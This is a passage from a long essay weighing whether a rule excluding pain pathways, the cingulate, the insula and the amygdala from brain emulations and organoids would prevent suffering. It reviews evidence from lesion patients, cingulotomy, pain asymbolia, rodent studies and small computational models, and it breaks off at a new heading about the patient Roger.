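Alta Charo, an emerita professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, accepts that a pain pathway in a dish sounds disturbing. In WBHM's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease*, she argues that the problem is mainly public perception. If the pathway for emotional aversion doesn't exist, she says, "then there's no suffering."

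This is right only if aversion depends on particular circuits, scientists can identify those circuits well enough to tell that they are missing, and the sensory side of pain is not unpleasant in itself. Most of the human evidence on these points comes from adults, whose sensory cortex developed alongside an amygdala and an insula. The assembloid resembles an early fetal stage and developed without either. Pașca says that researchers don't need to know exactly how such circuits assemble, because the cells find each other, connect in a meaningful way and produce new features. This self-assembly makes circuits easier to build, but it also makes it harder to be sure that a function is absent just because nobody built it in.

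Charo's conclusion is still very likely correct for four million immature cells, since there is little reason to think the tissue is conscious. In its guidelines, updated in 2025, the stem cell society also finds no evidence that any organoid senses pain, according to The Transmitter's *What is the future of organoid and assembloid regulation?* But the assumptions will matter more as assembloids grow, and the Asilomar report notes that nothing prevents researchers from adding more brain regions. Charo thinks scientists and regulators should look ahead rather than wait for a problem.

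In her argument, suffering depends on affective circuits. This supports most of the exclusion rule but weakens the case for banning nociceptive pathways. If leaving out affective circuits is enough to rule out suffering, a model of the pathway alone cannot suffer. Banning it would then be useful only as a backup, in case someone breaks the rest of the rule or the rule lists the wrong affective circuits.

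### People born without working nociceptors

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, whose nociceptors are missing or do not work, have lived with something like this backup since birth. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (2019) argues that the name confuses pain with nociception and proposes "congenital nociceptor deficiency" instead. The new name is better here because it leaves open whether such a person's brain could produce pain from another cause.

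At least one patient's brain apparently produced pain without injury signals. The case report *Tension-type headache as the unique pain experience of a patient* describes a 32-year-old woman who had injured herself countless times in childhood without pain. She felt physical pain once in her life, as a headache, shortly after her brother's sudden death. Grief doesn't require nociceptors, but her headache is only weak evidence that pain can also occur without them, because a few surviving nerve fibres might explain it.

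*Pain suffering and the self. An active allostatic inference explanation* cites studies in which these patients felt distress when they saw pictures of other people's injuries, even though they had never felt such injuries themselves. It suggests that thinking about what others go through can be enough to cause this distress. A snarling dog or a late-night call from a hospital can trigger fear in them too. These signals reach the amygdala through the eyes and ears, so a fault in the nociceptors would not block them.

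A defender of the ban could reply that these patients still show that nociception is necessary for bodily pain. A reader raised much the same objection with the pain scientist Lorimer Moseley in *What about congenital insensitivity to pain?*, on the website of the International Association for the Study of Pain. The objection has some force, since these patients do not feel the pain that an injury would cause in anyone else. But it applies only to bodily pain, and leaving out nociception would not prevent dread or despair in a model capable of them.

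### Pain without a signal from the body

Some phantom limb pain may depend on signals from outside the brain and spinal cord, because the severed nerves can keep firing without a current injury. Phantom limb pain may therefore not be a clear example of pain that the brain produces without input from the body, though it is often used as one.

Central pain is better evidence. It follows damage to the brain or spinal cord itself, such as a stroke in the thalamus, and can feel like burning in a part of the body that is otherwise numb. Surgeons see something similar after they cut the spinothalamic tract to relieve cancer pain that nothing else controls. The relief is often good at first but tends to fade over months or years, and some patients develop new pain in the area the operation numbed.

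Deleting the nociceptive pathways from a finished emulation would be more like this kind of damage than like being born without nociceptors, because the remaining circuits would come from a brain that had always received injury signals. Central pain often takes weeks or months to appear, probably because the nervous system reorganises after the damage. It may therefore be less likely in a model with fixed connections than in one that keeps learning.

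Researchers could also bypass a missing pathway by stimulating a simulated amygdala directly, without simulating nociceptors or a spinal cord. Shiu's team stimulated the taste neurons of its simulated fly in much the same way.

This part of the rule therefore removes a common trigger of suffering but not the capacity to suffer. That would still help in an emulation of a whole animal, since pinching a simulated mouse's tail would probably no longer hurt it. A model of the spinal cord alone has no brain for the injury signals to reach, so barring it would hold back pain research and protect nobody, unless a spinal cord can suffer by itself, which hardly anyone believes.

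## The cingulate and insular cortex

If suffering depends on affective circuits, as Charo assumes, the exclusion rule has to specify the right ones. The anterior cingulate and the insula are obvious candidates, because brain scans, surgery, strokes and animal experiments have linked them to the unpleasantness of pain. The evidence is better for the cingulate than for the insula, and some findings suggest that removing either region could make pain worse.

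### Changing unpleasantness by hypnosis

More intense pain is usually also more unpleasant, so an ordinary scan cannot show whether a brain region responds to the intensity or the unpleasantness. To separate the two, Pierre Rainville and colleagues hypnotised volunteers for *Pain affect encoded in human anterior cingulate but not somatosensory cortex* (1997) and suggested that a pain would feel more or less unpleasant. They then scanned the volunteers with positron emission tomography (PET), which measures blood flow with a radioactive tracer. According to *Hypnosis and pain research (hypnotic analgesia research)*, the volunteers were highly hypnotisable and held a hand in water at a neutral 35°C or a painful 47°C.

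The volunteers' ratings of unpleasantness moved in the suggested direction, while their ratings of intensity hardly changed. Activity in the anterior cingulate rose and fell with the unpleasantness, but activity in the primary somatosensory cortex did not change significantly. *Brain Imaging Studies of the Hypnotic Modulation of Pain Sensation* (Rainville, 1998) reports that the insula responded to the painful heat, but that its response did not differ between the two kinds of suggestion. The experiment therefore supports listing the cingulate but not the insula.

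The group also ran the reverse experiment, suggesting to participants that the pain would be stronger or weaker. The main change was then in the primary somatosensory cortex, and *Cortical representation of the sensory dimension of pain* describes the two results as a double dissociation. That would suit the exclusion rule very well, but the unpleasantness also changed in the reverse experiment, because stronger pain felt worse. If the cingulate encodes unpleasantness, its activity should have changed too, yet Rainville found only a small difference there, which was not statistically significant. A null result in an early PET study doesn't refute the theory, but the theory also relies on a null result from the same method, the lack of change in the somatosensory cortex in the first experiment. Bushnell, Duncan and colleagues (1999) point out in *Pain perception* that scans do not consistently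 show the primary somatosensory cortex responding to pain.

Hypnosis also changes more than how pain feels. Rainville found that the suggestions strongly increased activity in the frontal lobes, and that hypnosis alone increased activity further back in the cingulate, perhaps because that area is involved in attention or in controlling the hand. The change in the cingulate might therefore reflect how closely the volunteers attended to the pain, or how strongly they wanted to pull away, rather than how unpleasant it was.

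### Cingulotomy

Surgeons have tested the cingulate more directly by destroying part of it. In a cingulotomy, the surgeon passes an electrode through a small hole in the skull and heats its tip to destroy a little of the anterior cingulate and the cingulum, the fibre bundle beneath it. This is usually done on both sides of the brain. The operation began in 1948 as a treatment for psychiatric illness. In 1962 Eldon Foltz and Lowell White reported using it for pain in 16 patients, six of whom had cancer.

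Kollenburg, Arnts and colleagues (2024) report in *The cingulum* that six of the ten patients without cancer had good or excellent relief three months after the operation. At two years the surgeons were still following six of the ten, and four of those had similar relief. Among the cancer patients, four of six had good or excellent relief at one month. Some people who have had a cingulotomy say that their pain no longer worries them, or that it is "not particularly bothersome". We would expect this if the operation removed the unpleasantness of pain but left the sensation.

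Kollenburg and colleagues also pooled the studies published since. They counted patients as responders if their pain scores or use of painkillers fell by at least 30%, or if the original study rated the result as good. Of the patients assessed, 59% (90 of 152) had responded by three months, 49% (43 of 88) at three to six months and 77% (99 of 129) at a year or more. The late rise probably reflects which studies followed patients for that long. The long-term figure for cancer pain is nine out of 11, the same as the result of a later series by Foltz and White. *Cingulotomy for Intractable Pain* cites another pooled series, in which 67% of 224 patients had significant relief after the operation, but only 56% of the 156 with at least three months of follow-up.

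A patient whose pain has fallen by 30% still has most of it. Feinstein and colleagues describe a more recent study in which most patients were still in significant pain a year after surgery, although they dwelt on it less. They also criticise the early studies for lacking proper control groups and judging success mainly by whether patients had withdrawal symptoms from their opioid painkillers. According to *The cingulum bundle*, the operation also cuts fibres from many places outside the cingulate, including the amygdala and part of the thalamus, so some of the relief may come from disconnecting regions that the surgeon never touched.

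Larger lesions are also hard to interpret. Reports from the early 1950s describe patients with extensive damage to the anterior cingulate on both sides who were markedly indifferent to pain. But these patients also had akinetic mutism, in which a person is awake but hardly moves or speaks, so they would have seemed indifferent to almost any stimulus.

According to Feinstein and colleagues, only two studies have measured how people respond to controlled painful stimuli after a cingulotomy, and both found the opposite of what the affective theory predicts. Each tested one patient, who rated the pain as more intense and more unpleasant after the operation. In the second study, *Quantitative somatic sensory testing and functional imaging* (2008), Greenspan, Coghill and colleagues used water at painful temperatures to test a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder before and after surgery.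 Before surgery, painful heat activated the middle part of the cingulate on both sides. Afterwards, it activated a region around the right insula instead. Greenspan and colleagues suggest that the cingulate normally restrains this region and that the operation removed this restraint.

Two patients is a very small sample, and neither had the operation for chronic pain. A dip in hot water also gives a patient much less to dread than years of cancer pain. Perhaps cingulotomy makes people worry less about pain without making it less unpleasant from moment to moment. That would be worthwhile for someone with cancer, but it would also mean that a model without a cingulate could still be hurt.

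### What rats and mice learn from pain

Rats cannot rate how unpleasant a pain is, so researchers study what they learn to avoid. Johansen, Fields and Manning (2001), in *The affective component of pain in rodents*, injected formalin, an irritating chemical, into a rat's hind paw and kept the rat in one compartment while the paw hurt. Normal rats later stayed away from that compartment. Rats without working neurons in the front part of the anterior cingulate lifted and licked the paw as much as the others but avoided the compartment much less. It looks as if the injury still registered with these rats but didn't feel as bad.

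But the rats might have felt the pain as before and failed to learn from it. In 2004 Johansen and Fields taught rats to avoid a place by chemically exciting the anterior cingulate while the rats were in it, without injuring them, and described this activity as a teaching signal. A rat that suffers as much as ever but cannot learn from its suffering would behave in the avoidance test just like a rat that does not mind the pain. Other results are harder to explain as a failure of learning. *Dissecting the Neural Circuitry for Pain Modulation and Chronic Pain* describes experiments in which cingulate lesions prevented the anxious and depressed behaviour that often follows a nerve injury, without reducing the animals' oversensitivity to touch. In healthy mice, exciting cingulate neurons was enough to produce this behaviour.

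Recent work has narrowed the search to particular cells. Drugs such as morphine and fentanyl act mainly on mu-opioid receptors, which some cingulate neurons carry. Animals in lasting pain normally come to prefer a place where a treatment relieved their pain. According to *Mu-opioid and nociceptin receptors show divergent, cell-type-specific actions*, they lose this preference when researchers kill the neurons with these receptors in the front of the cingulate, even though the treatment still reduces their oversensitivity to heat and touch. They still learn to prefer a place where they received cocaine, so they can still remember places and find things rewarding.

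Perez, Mineur and colleagues (2025), in *An Anterior Cingulate Cortex Neuronal Ensemble Controls Contextual Opioid Analgesic Tolerance*, found that fentanyl reduces the activity of the cingulate's principal neurons in mice that have never had an opioid. It does not do so in fentanyl-tolerant mice when they are in a place where they expect the drug. When the researchers silenced the cingulate in that place, the tolerance disappeared. In mice that had received no opioid, silencing it did not change their reaction to heat.

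This is probably the best evidence that part of the cingulate contributes to how bad pain feels. But other neurons there reduce pain. Chen (2024) traced placebo-like pain relief in mice to neurons that run from the front of the cingulate to a relay in the brainstem, and these neurons became more active when the mice expected relief. Gu, Uhelski and colleagues (2015), in *Pain Inhibition by Optogenetic Activation of Specific Anterior Cingulate Cortical Neurons*, reduced pain behaviour in mice by exciting the region's inhibitory neurons. *The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing* reports that electrical stimulation of the cingulate made animals with a nerve injury less inclined to avoid painful contact with the paw.

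The entry "cingulate cortex" is therefore too broad for the exclusion rule. The best evidence concerns certain cells near the front, but the rule would also remove the back of the cingulate, about which these experiments provide almost no evidence, and neurons that relieve pain.

### Stimulating and damaging the insula

Before operating on people with severe epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in the brain and pass small currents through them to learn what each site does. Mazzola, Isnard and colleagues (2012), in *Stimulation of the human cortex and the experience of pain*, reviewed more than 4,000 such stimulations in 164 patients. Only about 1.4% caused pain, and all the painful sites were in the posterior insula or the neighbouring part of the secondary somatosensory cortex.

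This is good evidence that activity in the posterior insula can cause pain, at least in an otherwise intact brain. But it fits the exclusion rule badly, because the rule permits the secondary somatosensory cortex. Patients in such studies tend to describe burning, stinging or electric shocks in a particular part of the body. So the posterior insula, which is excluded as an emotional area, may be closer to a sensory one.

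The main reason to connect the insula with unpleasantness is pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain without the normal distress or withdrawal. In 1965 the neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that damage to the insula could cause it by disconnecting the secondary somatosensory cortex from the limbic system, a loose name for the structures involved in emotion. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues seemed to confirm this when they described six stroke patients with the condition, all of whom had damage to the insula on one side.

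Feinstein and colleagues point out that the damage often extended well beyond the insula, into the parietal operculum, the secondary somatosensory cortex and the supramarginal gyrus, an area of the parietal lobe just above. The patients were also still in the acute phase after their strokes, and by 2015 nobody had replicated the finding. The lesion was also large in the first known case, which Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described in 1928. The autopsy later showed that it was centred on the supramarginal gyrus, and Schilder attributed the condition to damage there. Klein and Duval (2023), in *Is Pain Asymbolia a Deficit or a Syndrome*, think that a lesion of that size probably also reached the insula or the fibres that connect to it.

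Among other patients with insular damage, some need a stronger stimulus before they feel pain, while others become more sensitive to it. In one study that Feinstein and colleagues cite, damage to the posterior insula impaired the sense of temperature more than the sense of pain. Nearly all of this evidence comes from damage on one side, so the other insula may have compensated.

Damage to the insula can also cause pain. Garcia-Larrea, Perchet and colleagues (2010), in *Operculo-insular pain (parasylvian pain)*, examined 270 patients with abnormal bodily sensation and found five with central pain who had lost the ability to feel temperature and painful stimuli but kept their other sensations. The condition is rare, but Feinstein and colleagues mention a patient in one of the original case reports who killed himself to escape the pain.

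The neuroanatomist Bud Craig (1998) noted that cool objects often make central pain worse. To explain the pain, he proposed that the pathway carrying temperature signals to the insula normally restrains another pathway, which runs through the middle of the thalamus to the anterior cingulate. In his account, when damage interrupts the first pathway, the second becomes overactive and the patient feels burning pain without being burned.

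The region-level equation given earlier shows how a deletion could do the same thing to a model. Let $x_I$ be the activity of the insula and $x_C$ that of the cingulate, and suppose for simplicity that the insula inhibits the cingulate directly with strength $w$, while other inputs excite it by an amount $u$. If the cingulate's activity decays when nothing drives it, it settles at

$$x_C = u - w\,x_I$$

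Deleting the insula sets $x_I$ to zero, and the cingulate's activity rises to $u$, even though its other inputs haven't changed. Craig's theory may be wrong, and the real circuit is more complicated. But the same arithmetic applies to any region that inhibits another, so a modeller can't assume that deleting a region linked to pain will reduce pain.

### What pain asymbolia shows

Even if damage to the insula does cause pain asymbolia, philosophers disagree about what the patients have lost. Nikola Grahek, whose *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* (2007) made the condition well known among philosophers, thought that normal pain has a sensory part and an affective part, which the limbic system supplies. On his account, damage to the posterior insula prevents the two from joining, so the patient still feels something recognisable as pain but does not find it unpleasant and is not motivated to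 do anything about it.

Grahek saw this as half of a double dissociation, and some patients seem to show the other half. Nagasako (2003) mentions people who can describe an unpleasant reaction to a stimulus but cannot say where on the body the stimulus was. *Pain behavior without pain sensation* (Hagiwara, Garcia-Larrea and colleagues, 2020) describes a different pattern in four people with epilepsy, who behaved as if they were in pain during seizures but reported no pain. So even in people, pain behaviour can occur without pain that they can report.

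Colin Klein thinks that people with asymbolia feel normal pain but no longer care about the integrity of their bodies. They have reportedly also ignored loud noises, threatening gestures and oncoming trucks, which a missing component of pain would not explain. Klein thinks of a pain as a kind of command, such as an order to keep weight off a smashed toe, and someone who does not care about the toe has no motive to obey.

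David Bain combines the two views in *Pains That Don't Hurt* (2014). He agrees with Grahek that the patients' pains lack something and with Klein that the patients have stopped caring about their bodies, and he thinks the loss of care explains the lack. According to Bain, an ordinary pain is unpleasant because it presents the state of the body as bad, and a person who doesn't care about her body cannot experience her pain that way.

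On Klein's view, asymbolia resembles depersonalisation, in which people feel detached from themselves. Klein and Duval quote a patient from 1907 who said that being pricked felt as if it were happening to someone else. Some philosophers doubt that the cases provide enough evidence for such theories. It can also be hard to tell whether a patient feels pain but does not mind it or feels no pain, since the behaviour may be the same.

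Grahek's view suits the exclusion rule best, because if unpleasantness is a separate component of pain, engineers could in principle leave it out. If Klein or Bain is right, engineers would have to leave out whatever makes a creature care about its body, and nobody has shown that this is located in the insula or any other single region.

Even that might not be enough to prevent suffering. Klein and Duval describe a French patient called Alexandrine, whose case Gabriel Revault d'Allonnes published in 1905. She did not react to pinpricks over most of her body, and heat and cold did not bother her, but she was greatly distressed that she no longer felt any emotion towards her husband and child.

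### The pain matrix and its critics

The cingulate and the insula reliably become active in scans of people in pain, which is part of the appeal of listing them, but they also become active in people who are not in pain. In *A multisensory investigation of the functional significance of the "pain matrix"*, Mouraux, Diukova and colleagues (2011) scanned volunteers while giving them painful stimuli, harmless touches, sounds and flashes of light. All four produced much the same pattern of activity, including in the insula and the cingulate, and the response was larger when a stimulus seemed more salient (more likely to stand out and draw attention). This supports the idea that these regions respond to anything urgent rather than to pain in particular.

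Salomons, Iannetti and colleagues (2016), in *The "Pain Matrix" in Pain-Free Individuals*, scanned two people who had never felt pain because of a congenital insensitivity to it. Stimuli that would hurt most people produced the same pattern of activity in them as in four healthy volunteers. Although the sample was small, even one such case would show that the pattern can occur without pain. Activity in the cingulate and the insula on a scan is therefore not enough to show that somebody is in pain.

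The scans may still be missing a real difference, because each small cube of tissue they measure contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and separate groups within it could respond to pain and to loud noises. Surgeons have recorded from single neurons in the anterior cingulate during cingulotomies. *The role of endogenous opioid neuropeptides in neurostimulation-driven analgesia* reports that some of these neurons responded to painful heat and pressure but not to harmless stimuli. It also reports that similar neurons in rabbits responded to injury anywhere on the body. Such neurons could signal serious harm but would be of little use for locating it.

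These recordings are better evidence for a specific role in pain than the scans are. They aren't conclusive, though, because a harmless touch is usually less salient than a painful one. A fairer comparison would use a harmless stimulus that was equally salient.

### Running one region alone

None of these experiments shows that the cingulate or insular cortex would suffer by itself, because the currents and chemicals acted on a region inside a working brain. The person or animal also had a body to care about and memories of earlier pain.

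A model of the insula alone would be unlikely to suffer on any of the three views of asymbolia. For Grahek, the posterior insula helps to connect a sensory signal to an affective one, and the model would have nothing to connect. For Klein, a pain could hurt the model only if the model cared about a body, and for Bain, its pains would be unpleasant only if it did. Nobody has suggested that an isolated insula can care about a body.

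An isolated cingulate is a little more worrying. If Grahek is right that unpleasantness is a separate component of pain, and if the cingulate can produce it alone, then a model of the cingulate might contain a vague unpleasantness with no location or cause. Very little evidence supports the second assumption. The modeller would also struggle to detect this unpleasantness, because cingulate activity can accompany pain, relief from pain or attention. Researchers can use an animal's subsequent behaviour to help interpret the activity, but an isolated model has no behaviour.

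The case for barring isolated models of these regions is therefore weak, especially for crude models that reduce the whole cingulate to a single number. The case is stronger when a model contains most of a brain, such as the simulated mouse cortex described earlier, because the cingulate's signals can then affect other regions. Leaving out the cingulate might make pain matter less to such a model, as cingulate surgery seems to do for some patients. Leaving out the insula alone would be risky, because damage there causes severe pain in some patients. The rule would exclude both regions, which should prevent the kind of pain Craig described if the cingulate is what makes it hurt. However, Roger, a patient studied by Feinstein and colleagues, had lost nearly all of both regions and still found pain extremely unpleasant.

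## The amygdala

Neuroscientists can trace almost cell by cell what the amygdala does when an animal learns to fear something. They know much less about whether it produces the feeling of fear. The answer matters for the exclusion rule because a circuit that only learns which sounds come before a shock could be harmless to simulate.

### How a sound becomes a threat

The standard experiment is fear conditioning. A researcher plays a rat a tone for about ten seconds and shocks its feet during the last second. After a few pairings, sometimes only one, the rat freezes when it hears the tone alone, and it may still do so months later. *Fear conditioning and the basolateral amygdala* (Sun, Gooch and Sah, 2020) reviews how this happens.

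Signals from the tone and the shock meet in the lateral nucleus, where some neurons receive both. The synapses that carry the tone signal contain NMDA receptors, channels that open only if glutamate, a chemical messenger, arrives from the tone fibres while the receiving neuron is already excited. The shock provides this excitation. Calcium then flows in through the open channels and triggers changes that strengthen the synapse, so the tone can later excite the neuron without the shock.

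The lateral nucleus sends its signal mainly to the basal nucleus beside it (anatomists call the two together the basolateral amygdala). The basal nucleus excites the central nucleus, the amygdala's main output. According to *Freeze for action*, connections from the central nucleus to the periaqueductal grey, a region of the midbrain, make the animal freeze, while others to the hypothalamus and the medulla control its heart rate and other automatic responses. Stimulating the central nucleus makes an animal freeze with a slow heartbeat and wide pupils.

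Lesion evidence supports this sequence. Rats cannot learn to fear the tone if researchers destroy the lateral nucleus before training, and they stop showing the fear if researchers shut down the whole basal nucleus. But Sun and colleagues point out that neurons in the lateral nucleus respond to a long tone for a few hundred milliseconds at most, so they should have gone quiet several seconds before the shock arrives. Animals can learn even when the shock comes some time after the tone ends. Nobody is sure what bridges the gap between the neurons' response and the shock. The sequence also isn't strictly one-way. *Population imaging of internal state circuits relevant to psychiatric disease* describes an experiment in which the lateral nucleus responded properly to a shock only if certain cells in the central nucleus were active.

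This account does not require the rat to feel afraid. In Scientific American's *Humans Can Feel Terror Even If They Lack Brain's "Fear Center"*, the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux says there is plenty of evidence that the amygdala contributes to responses to threats, but very little evidence that it generates conscious fear.

### Neurons that respond to pain

The best evidence connecting the amygdala to the unpleasantness of pain comes from mice. In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain*, Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues (2019) fixed miniature microscopes to the heads of nine mice and recorded the activity of neurons in the basolateral amygdala as the mice moved freely. They pricked each mouse's hind paw with a pin or touched it with painfully hot or cold drops. Between 13% and 15% of the active neurons responded to each stimulus, and 24% responded to at least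 one. The more of these neurons a stimulus activated, the more strongly the mouse reacted. About 6% of all the neurons responded to these painful stimuli but not to a foul smell, a bitter taste, a loud noise, a puff of air or an electric shock.

To find out what these neurons do, Corder and colleagues silenced them. They used mice engineered so that neurons active during a chosen period would start to make an artificial receptor. The researchers pricked the animals' paws during that period and later gave the mice a drug that quietens any neuron with the receptor. The mice still noticed a pin or a hot drop and jerked the paw away, but they attended to the paw much less afterwards and made less effort to escape. On a track painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other, normal mice soon learned to avoid the ends. Mice with the neurons silenced visited the ends more often and stayed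 longer.

The effect was fairly specific. Silencing did not change how the mice behaved in a maze that tests anxiety, and they learned to prefer sugar water to plain water as well as other mice did.

Corder and colleagues also studied allodynia in mice with an injured sciatic nerve. After the injury, a light touch activated many more of the pain-responsive neurons. When the researchers silenced the neurons that responded to light touch, the mice still withdrew the injured paw just as quickly, but they showed almost no preference between a cold chamber and a comfortable one.

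Rats with a disabled cingulate may avoid a painful place less because they fail to learn from the pain. That explanation works less well here, since a mouse does not need to learn to attend to a paw that somebody has just pricked. General apathy is also unlikely, because the mice still wanted sugar. Silencing the neurons could still have removed the urge to protect the paw without making the pain less unpleasant, and mice cannot report how pain feels. Corder and colleagues suggest that the neurons send a signal about how bad a stimulus is to other parts of the brain, which combine it with information about where the injury is and with memories of earlier injuries. They don't claim that these neurons produce the whole experience of pain.

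Human evidence on the same question is limited and contradictory. *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* describes H.M., a patient whose surgeons removed both amygdalae to treat severe epilepsy. In a later test, he did not find even the hottest stimulus painful, although healthy people did. The operation also removed part of the hippocampus and some of the surrounding cortex, so it is hard to be sure that losing the amygdalae was responsible. Roger's case suggests otherwise, because he had also lost both amygdalae but still felt pain.

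### Good and bad outcomes in the same tissue

The basolateral amygdala also responds to good outcomes. In Corder's mice, drinking sugar water activated 18% of the neurons. Most of these did not respond to pain, but they were mixed in with those that did. About 7% of all the neurons responded to both sugar water and pain.

What distinguishes the two groups is partly where their signals go. Amaya, He and colleagues (2026), in *Basolateral amygdala neurons await oscillatory recruitment into valence-relevant ensembles*, a preprint from September, labelled neurons that project to the nucleus accumbens, which is important for reward, and neurons that project to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, which is more closely linked to fear. After fear conditioning, the active neurons included a larger share of those leading to the bed nucleus. After extinction training, in which mice learn that a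 place where they received shocks is now safe, the pattern reversed. (Relief from fear is not quite the same as pleasure, so this is only indirect evidence about good outcomes.)

In rodent recordings, slow waves in the amygdala, at roughly 2 to 6 cycles a second, are associated with fear, and faster ones, at about 7 to 12, with safety. Amaya and colleagues imposed a rhythm of 4 or 8 cycles a second on the region while recording 275 neurons in six mice. Of these neurons, 35 responded preferentially to the slower rhythm and 72 to the faster one, while 70 responded to both.

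A rule that excludes the whole amygdala removes the circuits for learning that a cue predicts something good, as well as those for learning that it predicts something bad. A narrower rule could try to exclude only the neurons that signal bad outcomes. A connectome would help identify those neurons by their targets, but some neurons respond to both pain and sugar and would fall into both categories. The narrower rule couldn't be applied to a region-level model, which doesn't represent individual neurons.

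### A woman without amygdalae

The patient known as SM has Urbach-Wiethe disease, a very rare genetic condition that has destroyed both her amygdalae but left most of the rest of her brain intact. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal threats* (2013), she had not felt terror since the disease took hold in adolescence. Researchers had shown her snakes, spiders and horror films and taken her to a haunted house, but none of these frightened her, and neither did being held up at knifepoint.

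In *Altered experience of emotion following bilateral amygdala damage*, Tranel, Gullickson and colleagues (2006) had two experienced clinical psychologists interview a woman with this damage, focusing on her emotions, without telling them her history. Both judged that she expressed a normal range of emotion, and neither thought she had a psychiatric disorder. But they noticed that she described traumatic events without much feeling and seemed to lack a normal sense of distrust and danger. She came across to them as resilient, even heroic.

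Tranel and colleagues knew about SM's amygdala damage, so they interpreted these impressions differently and concluded that she does not experience some of the deepest negative emotions. They may well be right, in which case an emulation built without an amygdala might be spared much terror. But the two psychologists who talked to her at length about her feelings did not find that she lacked negative emotions in general. Two interviews with one woman can't settle how much she suffers, but they make it hard to believe that removing the amygdala alone would prevent suffering.

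### Panic from a breath of carbon dioxide

SM's apparent fearlessness had a limit. Justin Feinstein, who also led the study of Roger, and his colleagues tested her and two other women with the same disease. Each took one deep breath of gas containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel suffocated for up to a minute. The researchers expected the women to stay calm because studies in mice had shown that the amygdala detects carbon dioxide directly and helps trigger fear in response.

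All three patients panicked. They gasped, their hearts raced, and they tried to tear off the masks. SM cried for help. Afterwards they said they had been afraid of suffocating and dying. It was the first time SM had felt fear since childhood. In *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013) concluded that people can feel fear and panic without an amygdala. They distinguished fear of external threats from fear that starts inside the body.

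Just before breathing in, many of the healthy volunteers began to sweat and their heart rates rose, but the three patients showed no fear. We would expect this if the amygdala is needed to learn or recognise that the mask signals a threat. It also fits a report, cited in *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder*, that a patient with damage to both amygdalae could not learn to fear a cue.

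The Psychologist raised the question of whether the women felt fear as other people do or had only learned to use the word. The doubt is reasonable about people who have hardly ever been afraid, but the women's heart responses, behaviour and descriptions of the experience all suggested that they did feel fear.

Only three of the 12 healthy volunteers panicked, so the Iowa group suggested that an intact amygdala may normally restrain panic. I put little weight on the comparison.

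Six of the 15 people in the study panicked. If the amygdala made no difference, the chance that all three patients would be among those six would be 20 in 455, or about 4%. This result is less suggestive than it would be if the patients were unrelated, because two of the women are identical twins and may share other reasons for panicking.

In a later experiment, reported in *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (2016), Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues injected the twins with isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart race and can cause breathlessness. Unlike carbon dioxide, which also acts on the brain, isoproterenol acts mainly on the body. The twins did not know which injections contained the drug and which contained only salt water. At the highest dose both became more anxious, and one had a full panic attack and rated her breathlessness ten out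 of ten. The other did not panic or feel breathless. The experiment confirms that alarming signals from the body can frighten people without amygdalae. It does not suggest that they panic more easily than other people, since four of 15 healthy women panicked at the same dose.

The Iowa group thinks this fear may arise in the brainstem, the insula or the diencephalon, which includes the thalamus and hypothalamus. The exclusion rule bars only one of these regions entirely, the insula. An emulation that had a simulated body and kept the parts of the brainstem that monitor breathing might still be able to feel that it was suffocating.

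### A fear circuit of 29 neurons

Computer models of the amygdala are far smaller than that. *Basolateral amygdala oscillations enable fear learning in a biophysical model* (Cattani, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) describes one that learns to connect a cue with a shock. It has 29 neurons, of which ten can respond to the cue, ten stand for fear and nine are inhibitory cells of three types. Equations for the flow of ions determine when each neuron fires. The cue and the shock are streams of artificial input.

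Learning consists of a change in the strength $w$ of the connections from cue neurons to fear neurons. For two spikes separated by a time $\Delta t$, the change is roughly

$$\Delta w_{\text{cue first}} = A\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+}, \qquad \Delta w_{\text{fear first}} = -A\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_-}, \qquad \tau_- > \tau_+$$

A connection grows stronger if the cue neuron fires just before the fear neuron and weaker if it fires just after. Because $\tau_-$ is larger than $\tau_+$, weakening occurs over longer gaps between spikes, so randomly timed spikes would weaken the connection overall. Three types of inhibitory cells prevent this. One inhibits the fear neurons slightly more than the cue neurons, so the cue neurons tend to fire first. The other two create regular pauses, during which the accumulated weakening fades.

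In all 40 runs of the complete network, the connection became strong enough within 40 seconds for the cue alone to activate the fear neurons. When Cattani and colleagues removed any one type of inhibitory cell, the network learned nothing. As happens in rodents, the model's slow waves grew stronger after it learned, but not in runs where it failed to learn.

The model leaves out the neurons' branching shapes and many cell types and connections. It also leaves out the central nucleus, so it cannot make an animal freeze. Nor does it solve the timing problem that Sun and colleagues describe. Cattani and colleagues assume that the effects of the cue and the shock overlap. They suggest that acetylcholine and dopamine might keep the neurons active long enough for this to happen, but they do not simulate either chemical directly.

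This model has little, if anything, that resembles the conditions for felt fear. When the women breathed carbon dioxide, their bodies sent urgent signals to the rest of a working brain. In Corder's account, too, the amygdala's signal contributes to an unpleasant experience only because other regions receive it. The model's fear neurons send their output only to one another's inhibitory cells. They represent fear because Cattani and colleagues connected them to an input called a shock, and renaming the input "sugar" and the neurons "pleasure" would not change any of the equations.

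Cattani and colleagues note that the cortex contains similar circuits and that their model may apply to learning there. The exclusion rule would therefore bar this 29-neuron network as a model of the amygdala but allow a nearly identical one as a model of the visual cortex.

Tuna, Banks and colleagues (2025) built a larger model in *Basal forebrain innervation of the amygdala*. They simulated 1,000 neurons of the basolateral amygdala, 800 of them excitatory, to study how input from the basal forebrain strengthens its slow waves. They based the proportions of cell types and the connection properties on data from rats and mice. This makes the network more like a real amygdala, but it has no body to protect and no other brain regions to receive a warning. Anyone can download the complete model from GitHub, so a ban would come too late to keep it out of circulation.

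## Suffering after all three regions are lost

In 1980 a 28-year-old man known as Roger developed herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection that kills brain tissue. It destroyed about 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate and all of his amygdala across both hemispheres. His intelligence, speech and attention are still normal, but he quickly forgets new events and can no longer smell or taste. If these three regions are what make pain feel bad, Roger should hardly mind being hurt.

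### Four days of ice water

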